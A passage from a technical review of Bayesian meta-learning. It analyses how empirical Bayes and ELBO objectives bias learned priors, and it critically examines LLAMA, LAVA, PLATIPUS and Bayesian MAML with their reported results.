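$$-\frac{5}{1+\tau^2}-\frac52\log\tau^2.$$

This equals −2.5 at τ² = 1, 6.6 at τ² = 0.01 and 18 at τ² = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as τ² goes to zero. The optimum puts every φ<sub>j</sub> at θ, where an infinitely narrow prior has infinite density, while the misfit to the observations lowers the value by at most 5. The method therefore estimates that the tasks do not differ at all, and it would ignore the support set of any new task.

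The collapse may not show up in every run. If the observations were more spread out, with a mean square of 10, the curve would also have a local maximum at τ² = 7.9, and an optimiser that started nearby would stop there. That value is still below the marginal-likelihood answer of 9, and the curve would still rise to infinity as τ² approaches zero.

Turner and colleagues found the same spike in their time-series model when they used the most probable values of the hidden variables in place of a distribution, and the estimated noise variances went to zero. Their explanation is that the spike is infinitely high but infinitely thin, so it contributes almost nothing to an integral. Any method that averages over the parameters, even a crude one, avoids the spike.

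The Laplace formula for the marginal likelihood repairs the five-task example completely. Grant and colleagues add half the log determinant of the Hessian to the loss for each task. In this model the Hessian is 1 + 1/τ², and

$$-\tfrac12\log\tau^2-\tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac1{\tau^2}\Big)=-\tfrac12\log(1+\tau^2),$$

which is exactly the term in the true marginal likelihood. The objective that Grant and colleagues identify with plain MAML avoids the spike by another route. It scores query examples at the adapted weights and contains no prior density that could become infinite.

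The Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood is biased when the posterior is skewed. In the one-example classification problem, the true marginal likelihood is ½ whatever the prior variance, so the data provide no evidence about how wide the prior should be. The Laplace estimate is 0.496 for a prior variance of 1 and 0.443 for a prior variance of 100. A learner that maximised this estimate would shrink the prior only because the Laplace approximation is more accurate under narrow priors.

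### Learning the prior with a loose bound

The ELBO has a milder form of the same problem, without the infinite spike. It falls short of the log marginal likelihood by the KL divergence from the best available approximation to the posterior, and this gap changes with the prior and the noise level. The ELBO's maximum therefore shifts from the prior and noise level that explain the data best towards values where the approximation fits the posterior more closely.

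In the two-weight problem, with prior variance τ² and noise variance σ², the weights have a posterior correlation of −ρ, where ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), and the gap is −½ log(1 − ρ²). The gap approaches zero as the prior narrows or the noise variance grows, because the example then barely correlates the weights. It grows without limit as the prior widens or the noise variance shrinks.

If a large number of tasks each have one example at (1, 1), generated with τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the labels have variance 2τ² + σ² = 2.25.

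- If the noise variance is known and the learner fits τ², the marginal likelihood recovers 1. The mean-field ELBO has its maximum at τ² = 0.54.
- If τ² is known and the learner fits the noise, the marginal likelihood recovers 0.25. The ELBO gives 1.78, seven times too much.
- If both are free, the marginal likelihood cannot tell them apart, since one example per task determines only the sum 2τ² + σ². The ELBO does choose among the combinations, and it chooses τ² = 0 and σ² = 2.25, where the gap is zero. All differences between tasks are put down to noise.

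The last case is another form of the collapse in the previous example. A second labelled example in each task would let the marginal likelihood separate the two variances, because the two labels would share the same weights but have separate noise. But the ELBO would still have a gap that depends on τ² and σ², so maximizing it would still give biased estimates.

The thesis *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) has an example with the same pattern. The ELBO recovered the true prior standard deviation of 0.155 with a full-covariance Gaussian, but gave 0.092 with a mean-field Gaussian. The thesis describes the resulting harm to uncertainty as slight in that example. The size of the bias in neural networks has to be measured.

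A tighter bound does not always give a better prior. Turner and colleagues showed this with a time-series model in which the observations are the sum of two hidden chains. They compared mean-field inference with two richer approximations, one that keeps the dependence over time and one that keeps the dependence between chains. Mean-field inference necessarily had the loosest bound, because the other two families include it. But when they estimated the observation noise, one of the richer approximations gave too high a value and the other too low, while the mean-field estimate lay in between and could be the best. Learning suffers when the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood changes with the parameters, and a large gap does no harm if it stays about the same. All three approximations underestimated λ, the strength of the link between successive steps, often by a lot, and all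 three are less accurate when that link is strong.

Rochussen and Fortuin combine two remedies in a recent method for learning priors over network weights. Their approximate posterior keeps correlations among the weights feeding each unit, so it would be exact on the two-weight regression problem. Their training objective adds the log probability of the query labels to the ELBO of the support set, so the prior is trained to give good predictions as well as a good bound. They prove that, in the limit of infinitely many tasks, this objective targets accurate posteriors, a faithful prior and good predictions. When there are few tasks, they recommend fixing the prior on some of the weights, for instance at N(0, 1) in the last layer, to reduce overfitting.

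## Adding a Laplace approximation to MAML

MAML returns one set of weights per task, with no estimate of how reliable they are. In 2018, Grant and colleagues showed that the method can be interpreted in Bayesian terms as a rough way of estimating a prior from many tasks, and they used this interpretation to estimate some of the uncertainty that MAML leaves out. The accuracy figures in their paper are now out of date, but researchers were still debating its central claim in 2026.

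### MAML as empirical Bayes

Empirical Bayes chooses θ to maximise the marginal likelihood of the training tasks, which contains one integral over φ for each task. Grant and colleagues replace each integral with the likelihood at a single point:

$$-\log p(D\mid\theta)\;\approx\;\sum_j-\log p(Q_j\mid\hat\phi_j),\qquad \hat\phi_j=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log p(S_j\mid\theta).$$

D is the data from all tasks. Squared error and cross-entropy are both negative log-likelihoods, so the right side is MAML's objective with one inner step, up to a constant factor.

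The correspondence is slightly inexact. The sum includes only the query labels, evaluated at weights adapted to the support set, so it approximates the probability of the query labels given the support labels. The marginal likelihood of the whole task would also include the probability of the support labels. A θ that gives the query labels high probability after adaptation predicts well, but it need not be the θ that makes the tasks most probable.

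### Why a few gradient steps act like a prior

For linear regression, the point φ̂ has an exact Bayesian meaning. Suppose the loss has curvature λ along some direction in weight space. Each gradient step of size α then multiplies the distance to the loss minimum along that direction by 1 − αλ, so after k steps from θ a fraction (1 − αλ)<sup>k</sup> of the original distance remains. Now take a Gaussian prior centred on θ with variance q along the same direction. The peak of the posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, lies between θ and the loss minimum, and the fraction of the distance that remains is 1/(1 + λq). The two points coincide when

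$$(1-\alpha\lambda)^k=\frac{1}{1+\lambda q},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q=\frac{(1-\alpha\lambda)^{-k}-1}{\lambda}.$$

This is the one-direction case of a 1996 theorem by Reginaldo Santos, which Grant and colleagues rely on. Whenever αλ is below one, stopping early gives the same result as running to convergence with a penalty for moving away from θ.

The two-weight regression problem of the previous section illustrates the equivalence. Its single example gives the loss a curvature of 8 along the direction of the sum of the weights. One gradient step of size 1/9 from zero puts both weights at 4y/9, which is the posterior mean under the prior with variance 1. Two steps of the same size correspond to a prior variance of 10, and five steps to about 7,400. The number of steps therefore sets the strength of the prior, which weakens rapidly with each additional step.

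The implied prior also depends on the support inputs, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before the data arrive. If the example sat at (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 1), the same single step would imply a prior variance of 1/7. With a fixed prior of equal variance in every direction, the MAP estimate is the ridge regression estimate, which early stopping only approximates. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) proves that optimally tuned gradient descent, in the limit of tiny steps, has between 1 and 1.22 times the risk of optimally tuned ridge regression. In *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, Stark and Steinberger (2025) find that ridge regression can come near the best possible accuracy in their high-dimensional setting where early stopping cannot.

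The argument has a bigger gap for uncertainty. The example gives the loss no curvature in the direction of the difference between the two weights. Neither gradient descent nor the MAP estimate moves in that direction, whatever the prior variance. The equivalence therefore leaves the prior undetermined in exactly the directions where the posterior is widest. Grant and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the curvature matrix is positive definite, but a linear model with more weights than support examples always has directions without curvature.

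In a neural network, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the equivalence breaks down. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that the Gaussian interpretation is exact when the likelihood is quadratic in the parameters. For the general case, Grant and colleagues call φ̂ the mode of an implicit posterior. This is hard to dispute, since one can choose a prior that puts the posterior mode at almost any point, but for the same reason it gives no information about how wide the posterior is.

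*Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) makes the prior explicit. Its inner loop minimises the support loss plus a penalty on the squared distance from θ, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior of known width centred on θ. The result of the inner loop therefore still depends on θ after many steps, whereas in MAML that dependence fades as the number of steps grows.

The dispute resurfaced over language learning. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (a co-author of the 2018 paper) argued in 2025 that MAML can distil a Bayesian prior into a recurrent network that learns small formal languages. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026), Well, Tarshish and colleagues reply that the network's success depends on stopping training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When they trained one of the published networks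 for 55 passes, it overfitted on all 56 test languages. For the language made of n a's followed by n b's, the network trained on 1,000 strings placed the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38, while the Bayesian learner it was meant to match found the rule for every n.

The early-stopping interpretation predicts this overfitting, because more steps mean a wider prior. The overfitting alone therefore does not refute it. Well and colleagues' stronger objection is that MAML does not derive the number of steps. The user chooses it, and in the linear case that choice determines how much weight the prior gets.

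### The log-determinant term

A point estimate is a poor stand-in for the integral when the posterior is broad. Grant and colleagues therefore apply the Laplace approximation to each task's integral. Taking minus the logarithm of the Laplace formula and dropping a constant gives their objective:

$$-\log p(D\mid\theta)\approx\sum_j\Big[-\log p(D_j\mid\hat\phi_j)-\log p(\hat\phi_j\mid\theta)+\tfrac12\log\det H_j\Big].$$

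The first term measures misfit and the second measures distance from the prior. The third term, which is new, depends on the determinant of the Hessian H<sub>j</sub>. This determinant is large when the posterior is sharply peaked, so that only a small volume of weights explains the task. The third term therefore steers θ towards regions where many nearby weights explain the task.

The log determinant matters a lot on a small problem. In the two-weight regression with y = 1, the negative log marginal likelihood is 1.55, of which the log determinant contributes 1.10, the misfit 0.25 and the distance from the prior mean 0.20.

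### From the formula to LLAMA

Grant and colleagues call their method LLAMA, for Lightweight Laplace Approximation for Meta-Adaptation. It is unrelated to the later language models of that name. To run it on a neural network, they departed from the formula in several places.

| In the formula | In LLAMA |
|---|---|
| Expansion at a peak of the posterior | Expansion at the weights after a few gradient steps |
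| Hessian of the negative log-likelihood | Fisher information matrix |
| Full matrix | One block per layer, each a Kronecker product (K-FAC) |
| Prior implied by early stopping | Independent Gaussians with fixed precision 0.001 |
| Prior term −log p(φ̂ \| θ) | Absent from the training procedure |
| Weight ½ on the log determinant | Weight η = 10⁻⁶ |

Away from a peak, the slope is not zero, and the Laplace formula leaves it out. In the two-weight problem, expanding halfway between the starting weights and the peak gives 1.99 instead of 1.55. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) measures the effect in networks trained without meta-learning, using the Laplace marginal likelihood to choose the width of the prior. On handwritten digits, a small residual network had a test NLL of 0.252 with the expansion at the trained weights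 and 0.017 with the expansion at the true optimum of a linearised version of the network. The mean predictions were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the predictive variance. In a toy regression, expanding at the trained weights gave error bars wider than the spread of the targets. More training did not fix the problem.

As written in *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), the algorithm also uses mismatched data. It fits the weights to the support set by gradient descent, then computes the curvature at those weights on the query set. The resulting Gaussian approximates a posterior conditioned on the query labels, but its mean was fitted without them.

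The Hessian of a network's loss is too large to compute, and it can have negative eigenvalues, which would leave the Laplace approximation undefined. The Fisher matrix never has negative eigenvalues, because it averages the outer product of the log-likelihood's gradient with itself, over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. But it is as large as the Hessian, and *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2023) points out that even keeping only the blocks for single layers usually takes too much memory.

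K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse developed in 2015, shrinks each block. For one fully connected layer, let a be the vector of inputs and g the vector of derivatives that backpropagation delivers at the outputs. The block and its approximation are

$$F_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big].$$

The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of the left matrix by the whole right matrix. The approximation would be exact if inputs and derivatives were independent. In the middle layer of the sine network, with 41 inputs including the bias and 40 outputs, the full block has about 2.7 million entries, while the two factors together have 3,281. The log determinant also takes little computation, because it is 40 times the log determinant of the first factor plus 41 times that of the second.

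K-FAC keeps correlations between weights in the same layer, which a mean-field Gaussian would lose, but it drops those between layers. Dropping the blocks that link layers can only increase the determinant, so this step alone makes the posterior look more sharply peaked than it is. LLAMA uses K-FAC only for the determinant. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) later applied it to the outer-loop gradient.

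Early stopping implies a Gaussian prior with correlations and no convenient factorisation, so Grant and colleagues substituted a diagonal one. Its precision of 0.001 gives every weight a variance of 1,000, or a standard deviation of about 32. By the formula for linear regression, five steps of size 0.01 would imply a variance of about 0.05 where the loss is nearly flat. The method therefore uses two inconsistent priors, a tight one that determines where the weights end up and a very loose one that determines how uncertain they are. The loose prior enters only through the determinant, because the training procedure also omits the prior term, as the subroutine in their paper shows.

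Grant and colleagues chose the weight on the log-determinant term, η = 10⁻⁶, by cross-validation. The derivation gives ½, which is 500,000 times larger. Averaging the query loss over, say, 75 images would reduce the derived weight to 0.007, still thousands of times larger than theirs. The determinant covers more than 110,000 network weights while the loss covers a small set of query images, so at the derived weight any error in the curvature would probably swamp the loss. Whatever the reason for the small η, the objective they optimised is MAML's plus a weak regulariser, and it no longer approximates the marginal likelihood.

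### What Grant and colleagues measured

They examined uncertainty only in their sine-wave experiment. The amplitudes and phases vary as in the original MAML experiment, and the learner sees 10 points with inputs between −10 and 10. After adaptation, they drew sets of weights from a Gaussian centred on φ̂, with the inverse Hessian as its covariance, and plotted the resulting curves. The curves all look like sine waves and spread out more when the 10 points come only from the lower part of the input range.

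That judgement rests on looking at a few plots. Nobody counted how often the true curve fell inside the spread. A sine task has only two unknowns, so a grid over amplitude and phase would have given an almost exact posterior to compare against. A learner that knew every task was a sine wave of this frequency would be nearly certain after 10 accurate points, even if they covered only half of the range. The extra spread in the plots looks sensible for a network with a vaguer prior, but it may well be far too large or too small.

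The image experiment used 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet and a network of four convolutional layers. LLAMA reached 49.40 ± 1.83% accuracy and MAML 48.70 ± 1.84%, with 95% confidence intervals over 600 test episodes (an episode is one task with its support and query sets). The difference is 0.7 points, with an interval of about ±2.6 if the two results are treated as independent. Distinguishing a gap that small from zero would take more than 8,000 episodes, even ignoring the variation between training runs. LLAMA took 9 hours to train on one graphics processor, and MAML took 5. Grant and colleagues read the small gain as a sign that more accurate approximations would help further, but the data are also compatible with no gain.

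Reichlin, Tegnér and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Variance in Meta-Learning via Laplace Approximation for Regression Tasks*, reran LLAMA with the same η and got 40.19 ± 0.85% on this benchmark, about nine points below the original result. Their training schedule differed from the original, so the drop may reflect the setup as much as the method. In the same comparison, ANIL, a version of MAML that adapts only the last layer, got 45.94%.

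Neither image experiment measured calibration, because Grant and colleagues reported only accuracy, without NLL, Brier score or ECE. In their conclusion, they say they assumed a narrow predictive distribution and approximated it with a point estimate. The Laplace approximation affected how θ was learned, but the classifier still predicted with one set of weights, as in MAML.

They also warn that the Laplace approximation is inaccurate when the integrand is highly skewed or has several peaks, and suggest a mixture of Gaussians as a remedy. *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) adds that skew is likely for Bayesian neural networks trained on few-shot data. The integrand is skewed for the one-example classifier of the previous section, and it has several peaks for the celebrity photographs, where three rules are equally good. Few-shot learning routinely produces both problems, so the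 warning applies to much of the method's intended use.

### LAVA: curvature as a weight on each example

Reichlin and colleagues use the Laplace approximation for a different purpose in their method, LAVA (Laplace Approximation for Variance-reduced Adaptation). They start from the fact that many sine waves can fit a single support point, which they call task overlap. MAML's inner step averages the gradients of all support examples with equal weight, even though each example is informative about some parameters but not others.

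LAVA takes a separate gradient step for each support example i, which gives its own adapted weights φ̂<sub>i</sub>. It computes the Hessian H<sub>i</sub> of that example's loss there and treats the example as a Gaussian with mean φ̂<sub>i</sub> and covariance H<sub>i</sub><sup>−1</sup>. Multiplying the Gaussians gives another Gaussian, and its mean becomes the adapted weights:

$$\hat\phi=\Big(\sum_i H_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i H_i\,\hat\phi_i.$$

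If the separate estimates are independent and share the same mean, no other weighted average has a lower variance.

The sine curve y = u sin x + v cos x shows the effect. Suppose the true values are u = 2 and v = 1, both parameters start at zero, and the support points lie at x = 0 and x = π/2. With squared error and a step size of ½, the point at x = 0 gives (u, v) = (0, 1) and the other gives (2, 0). MAML averages these to (1, 0.5), half the true values. According to the Hessians, each point informs only one parameter, so LAVA takes v from the first point and u from the second and gets (2, 1). A step size of 1 would also give MAML the right answer here, but it would overshoot if both points lay at x = 0.

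In practice the Hessians are nearly singular, so Reichlin and colleagues add 0.1 times the identity matrix to each and rescale. The example then gives (1.91, 0.95). To save computation, they adapt only the last layer in most experiments, where the Hessian has a closed form. For a single output, the last-layer update is a least-squares fit with each example's error multiplied by a factor that depends on the step size and the length of the example's feature vector. This probably explains much of LAVA's advantage, since solving a linear system makes more progress in one step than gradient descent does.

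Mean squared error on sine waves, averaged over five training runs, was as follows.

| Support examples | ANIL | LLAMA | LAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 2.48 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.001 |

LAVA also had the lowest mean error on five simulated physical systems with 10 support points. On the pendulum, its error was about a third of ANIL's. Its lead over CAVIA, which adapts a small vector of extra inputs, was within the variation between runs on the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a neuron (0.17 against 0.19) and on the cartpole (1.02 against 1.14). LAVA's error was also lower than ANIL's on measurements of Beijing's air quality (0.047 against 0.076) and on radio signals (0.004 against 0.047). On 1-shot miniImageNet, it reached 46.69% accuracy, ahead of ANIL and LLAMA but behind the other four methods compared. Reichlin and colleagues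 attribute the weaker result to a labelled image inducing several separate peaks in weight space, which a Gaussian represents badly.

All of these results measure error. LAVA predicts from the mean of the combined Gaussian and discards its covariance. The one experiment on variance measured how much the adapted weights varied across 100 support sets drawn from the same sine task. They varied less under LAVA than under CAVIA, so LAVA's point estimate is more stable, but this does not test whether the Gaussian has the right width.

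That width is also open to doubt. The derivation multiplies one posterior per support example, and each already contains the prior, so the product for N examples should be divided by the prior N − 1 times. Reichlin and colleagues omit this division. Because their Hessians contain only the loss, the combined covariance in effect assumes a flat prior. With a single support point, where a measure of uncertainty would help most, LAVA's error is almost the same as ANIL's, and both return one confident curve.

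### Coverage at a true peak

Some of LLAMA's shortcuts become unnecessary if φ has few dimensions. *Variational meta-learning inference for low dimensional neural system identification* (Rufolo, Piga and Forgione, 2026) learns a map from a short vector φ to all the weights of a network, together with an encoder that estimates φ from the support set. On a new task, the method starts from this estimate, optimises φ to a peak of the posterior under a standard Gaussian prior, and inverts the Hessian there. Because φ has only 2 dimensions for sine waves and 20 for a vibrating mechanical system, the method needs neither K-FAC nor a substitute prior.

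Their sine-wave evidence is again a plot. With one support point, the prediction misses the true curve, but the band of three standard deviations keeps the shape of a wave. For the mechanical system, whose restoring force depends on its past motion, they compared the share of true values inside the intervals with the nominal share and report that the two agree. Grant and colleagues made no such comparison. The test is narrow, because all the test data come from one system with fixed physical constants, and the adaptation used between 100 and 5,000 time steps.

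Rufolo and colleagues acknowledge that such long records narrow the posterior to one peak, so the test does not show how a single Gaussian performs when there are several. When the record is short, different physical constants can produce nearly the same motion, and the approximation would ignore the competing explanations and understate the uncertainty. They propose fitting several Laplace approximations from different starting points.

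## Sampling several models for one task: probabilistic MAML and Bayesian MAML

A Laplace approximation describes one peak of the posterior. When a support set allows several solutions, it helps to sample several models that can each reach a different one. Two methods from 2018 extend MAML in this way. PLATIPUS, the probabilistic version of MAML by Finn and colleagues, adds random noise to the starting weights and runs gradient descent from each noisy start. Bayesian MAML updates a small group of models jointly, with a repulsive force that keeps them apart.

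### How PLATIPUS draws its samples

MAML uses the same starting weights θ for every task. PLATIPUS (Probabilistic LATent model for Incorporating Priors and Uncertainty in few-Shot learning) instead draws θ for each task from a Gaussian whose mean μ and variances σ² it learns across tasks. Each task then has two unknowns, θ and the task weights φ. PLATIPUS applies variational inference to θ but keeps MAML's point estimate φ̂(θ, S) for φ, which it computes by taking a few gradient steps from θ on the support set S.

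Finn and colleagues also derived a version with a distribution over φ. Its approximate posterior depends on the query labels, which nobody has at test time, so new tasks would need a separate inference network. They expected that network to work poorly because it would receive no gradient during training. With φ determined by θ, the problem goes away and the bound becomes

$$\log p(Q\mid S)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log p(Q\mid\hat\phi(\theta,S))\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta\mid Q)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

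The left side here is the likelihood of a simplified model in which φ̂ replaces the integral over φ, so the right side need not be a lower bound for the full hierarchical model. To make up for this crude treatment of φ, Finn and colleagues let the prior on θ depend on the support set too, and they found that this often helped. Both Gaussians are then centred one gradient step away from μ:

$$q(\theta\mid Q)=\mathcal N\big(\mu-\gamma_q\nabla\mathcal L(\mu,Q),\,v\big),\qquad p(\theta\mid S)=\mathcal N\big(\mu-\gamma_p\nabla\mathcal L(\mu,S),\,\sigma^2\big).$$

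The step sizes γ<sub>q</sub> and γ<sub>p</sub> and the variances v and σ² each have one entry per weight, so PLATIPUS learns five numbers for every weight where MAML learns one. A training update on one task goes as follows:

1. Take a gradient step from μ on the query set and add noise of variance v. The result is θ.
2. Take MAML's usual gradient steps from θ on the support set. The result is φ.
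3. Measure the loss of φ on the query set and add the KL divergence between the two Gaussians.
4. Adjust all five sets of numbers to reduce the total.

At test time there are no query labels, so the learner samples θ from the other Gaussian. It takes a gradient step from μ on the support set, adds noise of variance σ², and then runs the usual steps on the same set. Repeating this with new noise gives as many models as the user wants.

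Gradient descent from two nearby starting points can move toward different minima of the loss. A single Gaussian over θ can therefore produce a distribution over φ with several peaks, whereas a Gaussian placed directly on φ has only one.

### What the point estimate leaves out

All the spread in PLATIPUS's samples comes from the noise in θ. Once θ is fixed, the method treats the φ fitted to the support set as exact, although noisy labels would still leave φ uncertain.

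In the regression problem with two weights, suppose each sample draws θ from the correct prior, with variance 1 for each weight, and takes one gradient step of size 1/9 on the example at (1, 1). The step multiplies the noise along the sum of the weights by 1/9 and leaves the noise along their difference unchanged. The samples then have the correct variance of 1 along the difference, but 1/81 along the sum, where the true posterior has 1/9. The variance of the predicted mean at (1, 1) is therefore 0.025 instead of 0.22. Adding fresh noise of variance 0.25 to the label before each fit would restore the correct value. The error in this problem arises because the point estimate treats the labels as exact, so the samples agree too closely wherever there are data.

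The noise added to θ also has the same variance σ² for every task, so the sampled models start out equally scattered whether the support set is ambiguous or clear. Only the gradient steps that follow can make the scatter differ. In their discussion, Finn and colleagues call this a "relatively impoverished estimator of posterior variance" that might estimate uncertainty poorly when some tasks are more ambiguous than others. They suggest making the variance depend on the support set.

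The KL term determines how large σ² becomes, because σ² appears nowhere else in the training objective. For each weight, the best value is v plus d², where d² is the squared distance between the centres of the two Gaussians, averaged over training tasks. With that value the average KL cost per weight is

$$\tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{d^2}{v}\Big).$$

If the step sizes and the noise all go to zero, the KL term vanishes and the objective is MAML's. PLATIPUS therefore keeps its noise only if letting the query labels guide θ lowers the loss by more than the KL term adds. A larger weight on the KL term increases the penalty for a small v, which favours more noise and more varied samples. Finn and colleagues set this weight by hand, using 1.5 for regression, 0.01 for a two-dimensional classification problem, and between 0.05 and 0.15 for photographs. In the two-weight problem, a KL weight below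 one made the approximate posterior too narrow, and the photograph experiment suggests the same effect.

### The celebrity-photograph test

The most informative experiment uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. Finn and colleagues split the attributes into 25 for training, 5 for validation and 10 for testing. In each training task, the learner has to recognise a pair of attributes. The test tasks are the ambiguous ones described earlier. For instance, if the five positive examples all show young people in hats with their mouths slightly open, three pairs of attributes fit equally well.

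To see how many of the three rules a method finds, they drew 15 models for each support set and assigned each model to the rule under which it best predicted the query labels. Coverage is the average number of rules, from one to three, that receive at least one model. Accuracy is the share of images the models classify correctly under their assigned rules. The NLL covers all three rules and averages the predictions of 100 sampled models. The results are averages over 100 test tasks.

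| Method | Accuracy | Coverage (maximum 3) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 89.0 ± 1.8% | 1.00 | 0.73 ± 0.06 |
| MAML with noise added to the gradient | 84.3 ± 1.6% | 1.89 ± 0.04 | 0.68 ± 0.05 |
| PLATIPUS, KL weight 0.05 | 88.3 ± 1.1% | 1.59 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.05 |
| PLATIPUS, KL weight 0.15 | 87.8 ± 1.0% | 1.94 ± 0.04 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |

MAML's coverage is 1.00 because it returns only one model. Adding noise to MAML, without variational inference, raises coverage to 1.89, which is within the error margins of PLATIPUS's 1.94. But the noise lowers MAML's accuracy by nearly five points, compared with a drop of about one point for PLATIPUS. The noise PLATIPUS learns seems to move the weights in directions that help tell the rules apart and to do less damage elsewhere.

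Coverage is a weak test of a posterior because one model out of 15 is enough to count a rule as found. A posterior that gave the three rules equal probability would score 2.99. One that gave them 91%, 6% and 3% would still score 1.97, slightly more than PLATIPUS. So PLATIPUS often finds a second rule, but its models could still heavily favour one rule.

The NLL does depend on the probabilities. A classifier that gave every image a 50% chance of being positive would have an NLL of log 2, or 0.69 per image. If the reported figures are also per image, MAML does worse than this, despite its 89% accuracy. This is possible because the accuracy counts only the rule that MAML's model fits best, while the NLL also penalises its confident mistakes under the other two. PLATIPUS with the larger KL weight clearly improves on both versions of MAML. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that PLATIPUS's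 samples carry useful uncertainty.

Raising the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.15 improved coverage and NLL and lowered accuracy by half a point, which is within the error margins. Finn and colleagues tried no value above 0.15, so the best weight may be higher, perhaps one, as in the bound. They had only 19 validation tasks for tuning, all the test tasks come from the same ten attributes, and they did not report calibration.

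On miniImageNet, which has little ambiguity, PLATIPUS reached 50.1 ± 1.9% accuracy in 5-way 1-shot classification. MAML reached 48.7%, and Meta-SGD, a deterministic variant that learns a step size for each weight, reached 50.7%. These 2018 results are too close to rank the methods.

### Choosing where to collect the next point

Finn and colleagues also used the uncertainty for active learning, which means choosing which data to collect. The tasks were the mixture of sine waves and straight lines, with five starting points from a small part of the input range. PLATIPUS then received up to five more labels, one at a time, each at the input where its sampled curves differed most, while MAML received labels at random inputs. PLATIPUS's error fell much faster than MAML's over the first one to three extra points.

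This comparison changes both the model and the selection rule. PLATIPUS might have beaten MAML even with random points, and MAML might have caught up if it had used a simple rule such as "choose the input farthest from the existing points". Two more runs, PLATIPUS with random points and MAML with PLATIPUS's points, would have separated the two effects.

We can estimate how much the choice of point matters for the sine wave y = u sin x + v cos x, where starting points near x = 0 determine v but leave u almost undetermined. With a noise standard deviation of 0.3, one more point at x determines u with an error of about 0.3/|sin x|. A point drawn at random from −5 to 5 gives an error below 0.6 about 69% of the time, and a well-chosen one gives 0.3. A good rule for choosing points therefore helps, but it only has to rank the inputs correctly. PLATIPUS would request the same points if its variances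 were all a hundred times too small, so a model can do well at active learning even when its error bars are badly wrong.

The remaining evidence for PLATIPUS consists of plots. In the mixed regression problem, the sampled curves all look like lines or sine waves, and they spread out where there are no data. The spread shrinks as the support set grows, even though training used only five-point tasks. In a classification problem with circular boundaries and one positive example as the support set, PLATIPUS samples circles of many sizes, while MAML produces one of average size. A circle has only three unknowns, so here too one could have computed the posterior on a grid and compared it with the samples.

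### Bayesian MAML and Stein variational gradient descent

Taesup Kim, Jaesik Yoon and colleagues took a different route in *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*. Their method keeps M complete sets of weights, called particles, and updates them with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which Qiang Liu and Dilin Wang introduced in 2016. SVGD does not assume that the posterior is Gaussian or has any other fixed shape. Each update moves particle φ<sup>m</sup> by a small step ε in the direction

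$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[k(\phi^j,\phi^m)\,\nabla\log p(\phi^j\mid S)+\nabla_{\phi^j}k(\phi^j,\phi^m)\Big],\qquad k(\phi^j,\phi^m)=e^{-\|\phi^j-\phi^m\|^2/2h}.$$

The kernel k measures how close two particles are. It is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth h. One update has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the log posterior at every particle. This needs no marginal likelihood, because the constant disappears in the gradient.
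2. Move each particle along an average of all these gradients, giving more weight to those of nearby particles. This pulls the group towards regions of high probability.
3. Push each particle away from the others. For this kernel the second term equals k(φ<sup>j</sup>, φ<sup>m</sup>)(φ<sup>m</sup> − φ<sup>j</sup>)/h, which points from the other particle towards φ<sup>m</sup>.

With one particle there is no repulsion, so SVGD becomes ordinary gradient ascent to a peak of the posterior. Bayesian MAML with M = 1 is therefore MAML if the outer loop uses the usual query loss. With several particles, the simplest outer loop adjusts the M starting positions to make the particles' average likelihood on the query set high after a few SVGD steps on the support set. Kim and colleagues call this Bayesian fast adaptation.

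The prior in this method is a Gaussian on the weights with mean zero and an uncertain variance. Unlike the prior in PLATIPUS, it is not learned from earlier tasks. The knowledge from those tasks is in the particles' starting positions. If SVGD ran for long enough, its result would no longer depend on those positions, so the method must stop early to benefit from meta-learning. Kim and colleagues accept this because they consider full coverage of a task's posterior neither achievable nor desirable, and aim instead for a region of weights that is useful for many tasks. It is then unclear which distribution the final particles should match, and their spread cannot be checked until that is settled.

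### The chaser loss

Bayesian fast adaptation can still overfit in the outer loop, because that loop only minimises the query loss. Kim and colleagues replaced it with an objective that compares two groups of particles:

1. The chaser starts from the shared starting positions and takes n SVGD steps on the support set.
2. The leader starts from the chaser and takes s more steps on the support and query sets together.
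3. The loss is the sum of squared distances between each chaser particle and its own leader particle.
4. The outer loop adjusts the starting positions to reduce this loss, with the leader held fixed.

The leader stands in for the true posterior, which can't be sampled. In practice, n = s = 1 worked well, so the leader is one step ahead of the chaser. The loss is then the squared length of that step, which is zero when another SVGD step would leave the particles unchanged.

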